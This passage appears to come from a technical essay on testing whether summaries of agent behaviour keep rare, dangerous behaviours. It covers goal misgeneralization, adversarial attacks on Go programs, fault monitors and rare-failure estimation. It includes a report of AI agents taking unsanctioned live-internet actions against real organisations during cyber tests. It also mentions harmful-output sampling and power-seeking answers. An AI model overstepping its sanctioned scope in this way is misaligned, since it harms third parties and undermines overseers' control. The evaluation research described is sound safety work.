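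CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

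During training, "reach the coin" and "move right" predict the same behaviour. Suppose a policy-level code consists of one symbol for the agent's goal, and the decoder computes how to reach it. The symbols "coin" and "right-hand end" would receive the same agreement, log loss and occupancy scores on the training levels, no matter how many of those levels were collected.

A few unusual levels would not change the average much either. If 2% of the levels in a log had the coin elsewhere, and all levels were equally long, the wrong symbol would still score at least 98%. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of *training* levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. A small share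 of the states can therefore determine what an agent learns while having almost no effect on the summary's score.

Langosco and colleagues also designed a shift to distinguish two other descriptions, "move right" and "go to the end wall". They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The *critic*, the part of the system that learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest values to states with the agent at the wall. A summary based on the critic would therefore have predicted that the agent would stop there.

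Even the summary "move right" leaves out some of the agents' behaviour. They missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so they responded to it a little.

A shift can change which behaviour matters without introducing new objects. In another of the team's games, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The team found similar failures in mazes, including one where cheese was always in the same corner during training.

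### New opponents in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring the program into serious mistakes rather than by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training. A summary of KataGo based on games against ordinary opponents might omit this weakness.

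The main strategy is the *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo forms a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to detect that the opponent can capture it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on hand-made examples of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network. They then trained new opponents against each program. In the table, "visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move.

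| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different opponents, so the differences between them don't reflect search alone. Most of the successful opponents used variants of the cyclic attack, but the one that won 91% of its games used a new attack, which induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules prevented KataGo from recapturing.

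Testing KataGo against only a fixed set of opponents would have been misleading. After training on the hand-made examples, it never lost to Wang and colleagues' original opponent. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that opponent further against the defended program, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the opponent won 92% of games.

The same caution applies to summaries of game-playing agents. Pravetz's concept-based Go agents, for example, faced a single engine, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do against other opponents. An evaluator should include opponents trained against the current agent and use their training budget as a rough measure of the size of the shift. These opponents' win rates don't estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary play, because the training searches for cases where it fails.

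### Diagnosing faults with mutual information

More recent work summarizes an agent's behaviour with a few information measures and checks whether they change when a fault occurs. This tests whether the summary detects a disturbance, but not how much of the behaviour it preserves, because no decoder can recover the agent's actions from these measures alone.

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets. They sorted states into 1,000 bins and actions into 343, froze the policy and ran it for 20,000 steps. At step 10,000, they added noise either to the actions, to imitate a worn motor, or to the observations, to imitate a faulty sensor. The table gives the change in mutual information, in bits, for noise with a variance of 0.1.

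| Mutual information between | Motor fault | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next state | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| State-action pair and next state | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| State and next state | −0.80 | −1.83 |

The sensor fault caused larger drops in all four measures. The 0.058-bit change in state-action coupling is small for a measure that rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits during training, although according to the paper's abstract the fault produced "pronounced drops" in it. The other three measures separate the faults more clearly, but they may not be enough to tell them apart when severity is unknown. With ten times the noise variance, the motor fault lowered the information between successive states by 1.32 bits, closer to the sensor fault's figure.

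These estimates are also based on fairly sparse counts. Before the fault, the arm used about 150 different actions in about 27 states, giving some 4,000 possible combinations, but each estimate used a window of only 2,000 steps. Sparse counts tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. After the fault, the number of different actions fell to about 61, so part of the reported drop could come from less inflation. Reid and colleagues report one of four runs in detail and give no formal statistical analysis across the four.

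A larger study from the same team is Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*. They applied eight disturbances to each of 21 frozen HalfCheetah agents, for 168 trials. The disturbances included noisy sensors and motors, stronger gravity and a push on the body. Their main measure is

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)],

where S′ is the next state. They added the remaining uncertainty about the next state given the state and action, the remaining uncertainty about the state and action given the next state, and the difference between the two. The monitor raised an alarm if any of the four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average.

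The monitor with four measures detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for the same rule applied to reward. Each measure alone detected between 69% and 73%. But the study did not separately test for false alarms, and a monitor with four measures has more chances to raise one than a monitor that tracks only reward.

A rough calculation suggests this could matter a lot. The 36,000 steps after each disturbance contain 120 non-overlapping windows of 300 steps. If the measures were normally distributed and the windows independent, any single measure would cross the threshold at least once in about 28% of undisturbed trials. At least one of four independent measures would cross it in about 73%. The actual measures are related, so the rate for the monitor would probably lie between these figures.

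Many of the detections are probably still real. The median delay was 42 windows, or about 2,100 steps, since a new window began every 50 steps. Chance alarms from four independent measures would have a median delay of about 250 windows. But Hafez and colleagues counted every disturbance as something to detect, whether or not it changed the agent's behaviour. Some alarms after 1% sensor noise, for example, might therefore be false alarms in the table of four outcomes.

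*Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a latent summary. It studies robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A variational autoencoder compresses the model's internal representations of states and actions into codes. The researchers use these codes to estimate the entropy of the actions, the mutual information between successive actions, and the mutual information between an action and the change of state around it. A small neural network then predicts failure from the history of each measure.

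The measures also indicate the type of failure. Action entropy falls when a robot freezes and rises when it moves erratically. When a robot acts as if it were holding an object it never grasped, its actions carry less information about changes in state.

No single measure worked for every robot controller. In one simple test on the CALVIN benchmark, action entropy identified failures with a balanced accuracy of 92% for UniVLA but only 55% for GR-1, where random guessing would give 50%. Mutual information between actions and state changes had a balanced accuracy of 57% for UniVLA and 97% for GR-1. This is good evidence that a one-number summary can miss failures that a different number would reveal.

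The combined detector also worked with new models and environments without labelled failures from them, and reached 70% accuracy on real-world tasks. Yang and colleagues fitted a new autoencoder for each combination of model and dataset, so this is not quite the frozen test described above. The detector predicts task failure rather than the robot's actions, and a robot could change its behaviour substantially and still succeed.

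### Do unreachable states matter?

In a closed system, such as a game that always starts in the same position and never changes, an agent's behaviour in states it can't reach has no consequences. An evaluator who only wants to predict play in that game can safely ignore those states.

Most deployed agents, however, can end up in states that were unreachable in training. Witty and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trained on ordinary roads and then encounters a newly paved one. A different starting point can also put an agent in such a state. In their small grid example, the agent moves right at every step, so it can never reach the upper left corner from its usual start. But the corner is a valid starting point, and the goal is reachable from it.

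Unreachable states can also reveal which rule an agent follows in reachable ones. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a policy that relies on background colour because colour correlated with the best action during training. Such a policy is likely to fail when shown a new colour, which is unreachable in that environment, and also in reachable states it did not learn about. Testing it with a new colour exposes the shortcut. Similarly, no CoinRun agent could encounter a coin in the middle of a level in the original training set, but testing agents on such levels showed whether they had learned to "reach the coin" or "move right".

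The objection does set a reasonable limit on the test, because an evaluator who can invent any state can make almost any summary fail. Witty and colleagues consider only states that are valid in the environment, which excludes random patterns of pixels, and recommend choosing changes that users can expect in deployment. For the warehouse robot, the test should include a person in an aisle that was always empty in the log, but an image of pure noise only if the camera can fail that way.

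## Rare dangerous deviations behind a high average score

A summary can miss a dangerous behaviour even if the environment never changes. The two-symbol summary of the warehouse robot never predicts braking, yet its agreement on an ordinary working day is 99%. The omission barely affects the average, which weights each kind of state by its frequency:

A = Σₖ pₖ Aₖ

Here pₖ is the share of time the agent spends in states of kind k, and Aₖ is the agreement in those states. For the robot, the sum is 0.90 × 100% + 0.09 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%. Since Aₖ can't fall below zero, losing a behaviour with frequency p lowers the average by at most p. Losing all the braking lowers it by one percentage point. Losing an emergency stop that occurs once in 10,000 steps would lower it by only 0.01 points. The evaluator could not detect that loss from the average, because a score based on 10,000 steps has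 a standard error of about 0.1 points.

Log loss is little better if the evaluator sets a minimum predicted probability to keep it finite. With a minimum of one in a million, losing the emergency stop adds at most 0.002 bits to the average loss.

The formula also gives the minimum agreement that an average guarantees for one kind of state, which is 1 − (1 − A)/p. With overall agreement A = 99% and p = 1%, that minimum is zero. Guaranteeing 90% agreement on braking would require an average of 99.9%. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal agreed with their networks 97.9% of the time, so they could have missed every instance of a behaviour that makes up 2% of the test data. The same arithmetic applies to families of policies, where a filter that discards a few rare policies hardly changes the family's average.

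An agent that randomizes can also take a rare action in a common state. Suppose the robot accelerates sharply on one in 10,000 aisle steps. Its most probable action is still to drive forward, so a decoder that never predicts acceleration has 100% top-action agreement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested several language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled per request.

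### Scores that give rare states more weight

Suppose a second summary of the robot's policy gets braking right but decodes "drive forward" at the junction by the loading dock, where the robot turns. If the robot spends 1% of its time there, this summary also has 99% agreement. The table compares the two summaries.

| Score | Summary that loses braking | Summary that loses one junction |
|---|---|---|
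| Agreement | 99% | 99% |
| Agreement when facing a person | 0% | 100% |
| Error in the worst state | 100% | 100% |
| Average error in the worst 5% of moments | 20% | 20% |
| Agreement with people weighted 1,000 times | 9% | 99.9% |

*Critical-state fidelity* is the agreement within a chosen set of states C:

A_C = Σ_{s∈C} μ(s) · 1[â(s) = a(s)] / Σ_{s∈C} μ(s)

When C includes only encounters with people, the score separates the two summaries completely. If the engineer also counts every junction as critical, both summaries score 90%. The main weakness is that someone has to list the critical states beforehand, and a hazard missing from the list doesn't affect the score. An evaluator could avoid the list by choosing states where the agent's value estimates differ greatly between actions, much as VIPER does when it trains its trees. But those estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states,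 as Witty and colleagues found in Amidar.

*Worst-state error* is the largest error in any single state. Computing it doesn't require a list of dangerous states or knowledge of how often each state occurs. But if each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, one harmless mismatch gives the same worst-state error as the loss of all braking. The worst state is also hard to find when an agent sees camera images, because not every possible image can be tested. The largest error among the tested states is then only a lower bound on the true maximum.

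*Tail error* is the average error over the worst fraction α of moments, known in finance as conditional value at risk. For right-or-wrong predictions, it equals the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, so it adds no information beyond ordinary agreement. It is useful when some errors carry larger penalties than others. If missed braking has a penalty of 1,000 and every other error a penalty of 1, the tail error for the worst 5% of moments is 200 for the first summary and 0.2 for the second. The choice of α still matters. An emergency stop that occurs once in 10,000 steps makes up only 1% of the worst 1% of moments, so other errors can outweigh it unless its penalty is very large.

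*Harm-weighted fidelity* multiplies each state's frequency by a weight h(s) for the seriousness of an error there:

A_h = Σₛ μ(s) h(s) · 1[â(s) = a(s)] / Σₛ μ(s) h(s)

The first summary scores 91% if an error in front of a person counts 10 times as much as any other, 50% if it counts 100 times as much, and 9% if it counts 1,000 times as much. The score depends largely on this weight, which people can reasonably disagree about.

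People could disagree about many features of a risky situation. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) varied six that language-model agents face: the harm's intensity and scale, the target's susceptibility, the dependence of other systems, the presence of oversight, and whether anyone can reverse the action. They built 1,249 test items from 157 recorded runs and evaluated 20 models. When they removed the check before an action, 52.3% of the previously safe cases became unsafe. A single weight for "facing a person" would ignore most of these features. It would also miss that a feature such as oversight can change what the agent does as well as how much that behaviour matters.

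The weight also depends on how the reader will use the summary. A safety inspector may reject a safe robot if the summary wrongly predicts that it will turn in front of people, or approve a dangerous one if the summary wrongly predicts that it will brake. The second error is worse, so the weights should depend on the direction of the error as well as the state in which it occurs.

Keeping some harms out of the weighted sum can limit these disputes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, subtracts the expected cost of failures that have a price from its objective and sets explicit limits on harms that have no price. For the robot, an engineer could put a price on a wrong turn and separately require that the summary disagree with the robot in less than 1% of its encounters with people. This seems better than any single score when the hazard is already known. The engineer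 then has to show that the summary meets the limit.

### How many tests it takes to establish a limit

Let q be the true rate of disagreement in encounters with people. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent encounters is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. An evaluator who sees no disagreement in n encounters can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n (the *rule of three*). To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 encounters without a disagreement. Since the robot faces a person 1% of the time, collecting that many encounters takes about 30,000 ordinary steps.

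| Limit on disagreement when facing a person | Encounters needed, with no disagreements | Ordinary steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 million |

A single disagreement raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 470 encounters to establish the 1% limit.

The table treats every step in front of a person as a separate encounter. If each encounter actually lasts ten steps, 30,000 steps contain about 30 encounters. The summary may be either entirely right or entirely wrong within each encounter, in which case the evaluator has established a limit of 10%, not 1%. Counting independent encounters instead of steps avoids this mistake.

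Researchers in drug safety use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. For example, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial had a side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 0.1%. If only 100 of those patients were over 80, the bound for that group is 3%. An evaluator of summaries should divide by the number of encounters with people, not the total number of steps, since many steps may include very few encounters.

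*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reports zero events should consider how thorough the detection methods were. A log that records the robot's action once a second could miss a brief touch of the brakes. If the summary predicts no braking, the evaluator would then count a match, and running the robot for more steps would not correct the error.

### Importance sampling

The evaluator doesn't have to wait for people to walk past. *Importance sampling* draws test states from a distribution ν in which failures are more common, then weights each result to recover the rate under the original distribution μ:

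error rate = average of [μ(s) / ν(s)] × error(s), with s drawn from ν

Suppose encounters with a person make up 1% of ordinary steps and the summary misses braking in one encounter in ten, so it is wrong on 0.1% of all steps. A sample of 1,000 ordinary steps would contain one such error on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. If the evaluator instead stages an encounter in half of 1,000 tests, about 50 tests will show the error. Because encounters make up 50% of these tests but only 1% of ordinary steps, each error is weighted by 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02, and the estimated error rate is again 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. Its standard error is about 14% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 steps for the same precision.

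The estimate is correct on average only if ν gives some probability to every state in which the summary fails. If the engineer stages all the encounters in bright light and the summary fails only in dim light, the estimate will be zero. If ν includes dim light only very rarely, most samples will still give too low an estimate, and a few will give one that is much too high.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose ν when nobody knows which states are dangerous. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and another controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over. The trained agents failed too rarely to supply many examples, so the researchers used data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, to train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.

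To find a failure, they generated a batch of possible starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing each start with probability proportional to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. This gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are accurate. The table compares both methods with testing on random starts. The search figures are medians over five agents, and estimates count as reliable if they fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

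| Episodes needed | Driving | Human body |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, predicted risk | 5 | 33 |
| For a reliable estimate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| For a reliable estimate, predicted risk | 750 | 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues report median reductions of 198-fold and 3,100-fold for finding a failure, and reductions of 14-fold and 34-fold for estimating the failure rate. Estimation benefits less because it has to cover all the ways the agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure. The driving search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, or about six minutes including training the predictor.

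The results for the human body also show that a clean test record can be weak evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Training the agent took fewer than 300,000. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Using predicted risk, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

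The method assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. If they don't, the predictor may assign a low risk to states that are actually dangerous, and the estimate will usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They tested these ideas in 2018 on simple simulated tasks, so their speed-ups can't be used to predict the speed-up for a present-day agent.

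Their experiments measured failures of agents, not of summaries, but an evaluator could adapt the approach by training the predictor on errors from cruder summaries of the same agent. For example, a decoder that always predicts "drive forward" would miss the agent's braking in every encounter with a person, and each miss would be a training example. The evaluator would then use the predictor to focus tests of the better summary on people and junctions. The predictor would not help find errors that only the better summary makes, such as mistaking a patch of new floor paint for a junction.

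### Searching for failures without losing the probability

*Adversarial search* looks for the states with the largest errors, for example by adjusting a scene step by step to make the decoded action worse. It can reveal a failure that thousands of ordinary tests would miss, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a search can turn up behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can also miss behaviour if it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

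Importance sampling estimates how likely failures are, but it still depends on finding them. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this makes it at least as hard as adversarial search. They tested it on language models with one, two or four layers by estimating the probability that a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They used about four billion samples per input distribution to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method a budget of about 65,000 model calls.

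Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and uses the tail to estimate how likely the rare output is. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling, and they remain interested in it because it doesn't require a single example of the rare output. They also warn that a shift in the inputs can make rare outputs much more common, especially if an adversary chooses the inputs.

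*Sequential Monte Carlo* is another option when errors vary in size. Suppose the evaluator measures how many centimetres too late the decoded policy stops. It keeps the worst tenth of the scenes, then generates more that are at least as bad as the mildest one kept, in proportion to their original frequencies. After four rounds, the remaining scenes belong to the worst 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The probability of a severe error is the product of the shares of scenes kept in each round, and each share is large enough to estimate easily.

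*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's token representations, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour. The method doesn't suit a penalty that is always 0 or 1, because every scene without an error gets the same score, however close it is to producing one. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their agents for this reason.

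### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Jones and colleagues address a different problem, in which a developer tests a model on a thousand requests, sees no failures, and then deploys it on millions. Their method uses the *elicitation probability* of each request, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when no sampled answer is harmful, some requests have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the largest probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests.

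The extrapolation converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. Suppose the elicitation probability is at least 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous 1% of requests and at least 10⁻³ for the most dangerous 0.1%. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line continues, it shrinks by another quarter each time the share falls by a factor of ten, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst request in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

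In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. The researchers used a small set of requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of set sizes and models they tried, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

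The tail method was clearly better than assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. The normal assumption gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The tail method also did well in a second experiment, on whether any of a large number of system prompts would make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer.

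Most of the misuse forecasts cover only the probability of one specific answer, so they don't count answers that give the same information in other words. The researchers chose this measure because they could compute it without sampling. Fitting the line to ten requests also makes the result sensitive to which requests are in the test. The small and large sets of requests came from the same source, so the study doesn't show what would happen if users changed their behaviour after release.

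The same kind of forecast could work for a latent summary if the chance of error in each state can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it can when the agent or the decoder randomizes. If the warehouse robot's decoder doesn't randomize, its action in each state is either right or wrong. A test with no errors then gives the evaluator nothing to extrapolate from, so they can only bound the error rate with the rule of three.

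### The August 2026 count of unsanctioned actions

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations. AISI identified 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. The exercise measured what the agents could do and did not test a latent summary of their behaviour.

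Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of runs overall, but that rate describes none of the models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their combined rate is about 7%, so this doesn't establish that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

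Even these calculations are too confident, because the runs were not independent. AISI reports that the 19 cases formed a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity, and that some agents used accounts and files an earlier agent had left. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI therefore says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

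Describing every run as "the agent stays within the task" would have been right for 112 of the 122 runs, or 92%. The same description would be right even more often if deviations were rarer. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to real organisations. If each incident corresponds to one run, the description is right for 99.998% of those runs, and a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

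The two rates are not directly comparable because AISI's agents had internet access by design, while Anthropic's models reached the internet only because of a faulty configuration. If most of the 141,006 runs had no route to the internet, they provide almost no evidence about what a model does when it has one. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to divide by the number of runs in which the model could have reached a real target.

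## Summaries of a whole training run

People who summarize a training run usually want to know what changed and when, so the summary has to preserve each checkpoint's policy and the differences between successive policies. A summary can score well on every checkpoint and still lose these differences, because neighbouring checkpoints are often so similar that a single policy can closely match both.

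### How much of a change survives

Suppose the warehouse robot's training has three equally long periods. In the first, it drives forward everywhere. In the second, it turns at junctions but does not brake for people, and in the third it also brakes for people. An engineer summarizes each period with the symbols "aisle" and "not aisle", and the decoder returns the most common action for each symbol in that period. Agreement is 100% in the first period and 99% in the other two.

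The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how much several distributions differ:

JSD = H(Σᵢ ρᵢPᵢ) − Σᵢ ρᵢH(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the distribution of states and actions in period i, ρᵢ is the weight of that period and H is entropy. It equals the mutual information between an observation and its period, or the average number of bits that one state-action pair reveals about when in training it occurred. *Fidelity for differences* is the share of this divergence that remains after compression:

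R = JSD of the decoded behaviour / JSD of the original behaviour.

The table assumes that the robot meets aisles, junctions and people equally often in every period.

| Periods compared | Original divergence | Decoded divergence | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.090 bits | 0.100 bits | 111% |
| Second and third | 0.010 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| All three | 0.092 bits | 0.092 bits | 100% |

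The summary exaggerates the first change, because the decoded robot starts turning in front of people as well as at junctions. The summary also misses the start of braking completely. The two errors cancel over the whole run, so evaluators should report R for each pair of successive periods as well as the total.

A high R is not enough either, because the labels "first", "second" and "third" distinguish the periods perfectly without describing any behaviour. Using the step number as a code for checkpoints has a similar problem.

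If the robot sees camera images, the evaluator can't compute the divergence from counts, but can instead train a classifier to guess the period from an observation. The entropy of the periods minus the classifier's log loss on fresh data is a lower bound on the divergence. Computing this bound for both the original and the decoded behaviour gives an estimate of R, but the estimate is not itself a bound because it is a ratio of two lower bounds.

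### Cutting states and time into blocks

*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to build the summary itself. Its two-stage algorithm takes a list of transitions, each consisting of two successive states and the training episode number, with no actions or rewards.

1. Start with one box that covers every possible state. Try cutting it in two at many positions along each dimension, and keep the cut that most increases the divergence between episodes, calculated from how often the agent moves from one box to another. Continue cutting boxes until no cut adds more than a threshold α.
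2. Keep the boxes and cut the training run into time windows in the same way, until no cut adds more than a second threshold β.

The resulting code consists of the boxes, the windows and, for each window, the probability of moving from each box to every other.

In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze with two internal walls. The algorithm summarized the agent's 750 policies, one per episode, with 12 boxes and 10 windows, or roughly 1,500 probabilities. Two of its first three cuts ran exactly along the walls, although it had no information about where they were. The summary also kept behaviour that the agent later lost, such as often getting stuck below a wall.

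The second experiment used LunarLander and included a check on whether the algorithm would detect changes that had not happened. Bewley and colleagues ran a random policy for 250 episodes, then let the agent learn for another 250. The algorithm divided the run into six windows, and every boundary between them fell in the learning phase.

The algorithm selects cuts by how much they add to the divergence, but the study doesn't report what share of the original divergence the boxes keep. Estimating the original divergence from transition counts would be as misleading here as it is for camera images, because almost every transition in a continuous space occurs only once. The raw divergence between 750 equally long episodes would be log₂ 750 ≈ 9.6 bits, mostly from accidental differences. A classifier that predicts the time window of held-out episodes would give a more sensible denominator for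 the share.

The threshold α can also exclude rare behaviour. If the warehouse robot started braking for people halfway through training, a transition could provide at most one bit of information about which half it came from. Only about 2% of transitions start or end in front of a person, so a cut that isolates those states would add at most about 0.02 bits. Both experiments used an α of 0.05, so the algorithm would not make that cut. Bewley and colleagues suggest marking off regions of interest, such as goals and penalties, before the cutting starts, which would help with known hazards.

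### Behaviour codes for teams of agents

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies teams of agents. In one example, two training runs ended with similar returns, although the agents had learned to go to different places. The method takes whole episodes of states and actions, without rewards or any record of which policy produced each episode. A variational autoencoder gives each episode a *joint code* for the team and a *local code* for each agent, with 4 or 8 numbers in each code. The decoder predicts an agent's action from the current state and that agent's local code.

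In one task, three agents earned rewards by climbing any of three hills. The data were 25,000 episodes from all stages of 50 training runs. The error in predicted actions was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for an autoencoder that had only a joint code and 4.8 for a recurrent network. Some of the advantage over the joint-code version may come from a longer code, since three local codes can hold three times as many numbers as one joint code. The error of 1.3 is also weak evidence about the joint code, because the decoder never receives that code directly.

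Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the joint code separately with a *completeness score*. They grouped the joint codes into clusters, then trained a small classifier to predict a property of each episode from how close its code was to each cluster. On held-out episodes, the classifier's accuracy was 54% for the agents' final distance apart and 61% for their total return. Each property had five classes. If these were equally common, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the baseline-corrected scores would be 0.43 and 0.51. The joint code therefore contains information about both properties but leaves out a lot. The scores don't measure how much of the agents' overall behaviour the code retains, because they cover only two properties that the researchers chose.

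The codes can show a change during training and which agent caused it. In a game where two agents had to coordinate, one run repeatedly switched between two joint behaviours. The local codes showed that one agent had settled on a strategy while the other kept switching strategies.

The best-known application is to agents trained in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which two hiders and two seekers compete in a world with movable boxes and ramps. OpenAI had released checkpoints with human descriptions of their behaviour. Omidshafiei and colleagues selected four, described as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 episodes from each, shuffled them and trained the autoencoder on them without the descriptions. The codes formed clusters that matched the descriptions well.

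The researchers judged this match by eye, but they could have measured it with a classifier. Four equally common checkpoints can differ by at most 2 bits, so if a classifier guessed the checkpoint from the code with a log loss of 0.2 bits, the code would retain at least 1.8 bits of the difference. This would still be a fairly easy test, because people had picked these checkpoints for their distinctive behaviour, and it wouldn't show whether the code can separate two neighbouring checkpoints.

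The distance between two codes also doesn't measure how far apart they are in training time. Fort building appeared slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use did, although ramp use came between them in training. The researchers suggest that fort building and ramp defence both make it hard for seekers to find the hiders.

### Training stages from weight statistics

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, summarize training using the network's weights rather than its behaviour. They compute 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and then fit a *hidden Markov model*, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical range of statistics, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They choose the number of states with a criterion that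 penalizes complexity, using a held-out 20% of runs.

Hu and colleagues' experiments used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. They trained networks from 40 random seeds on each task. In modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113, the model of the training runs had six hidden states, so the code for a checkpoint is at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Some runs went directly from the first hidden state to the one with low error, while slower runs passed through one or two others, which the paper calls *detour states*.

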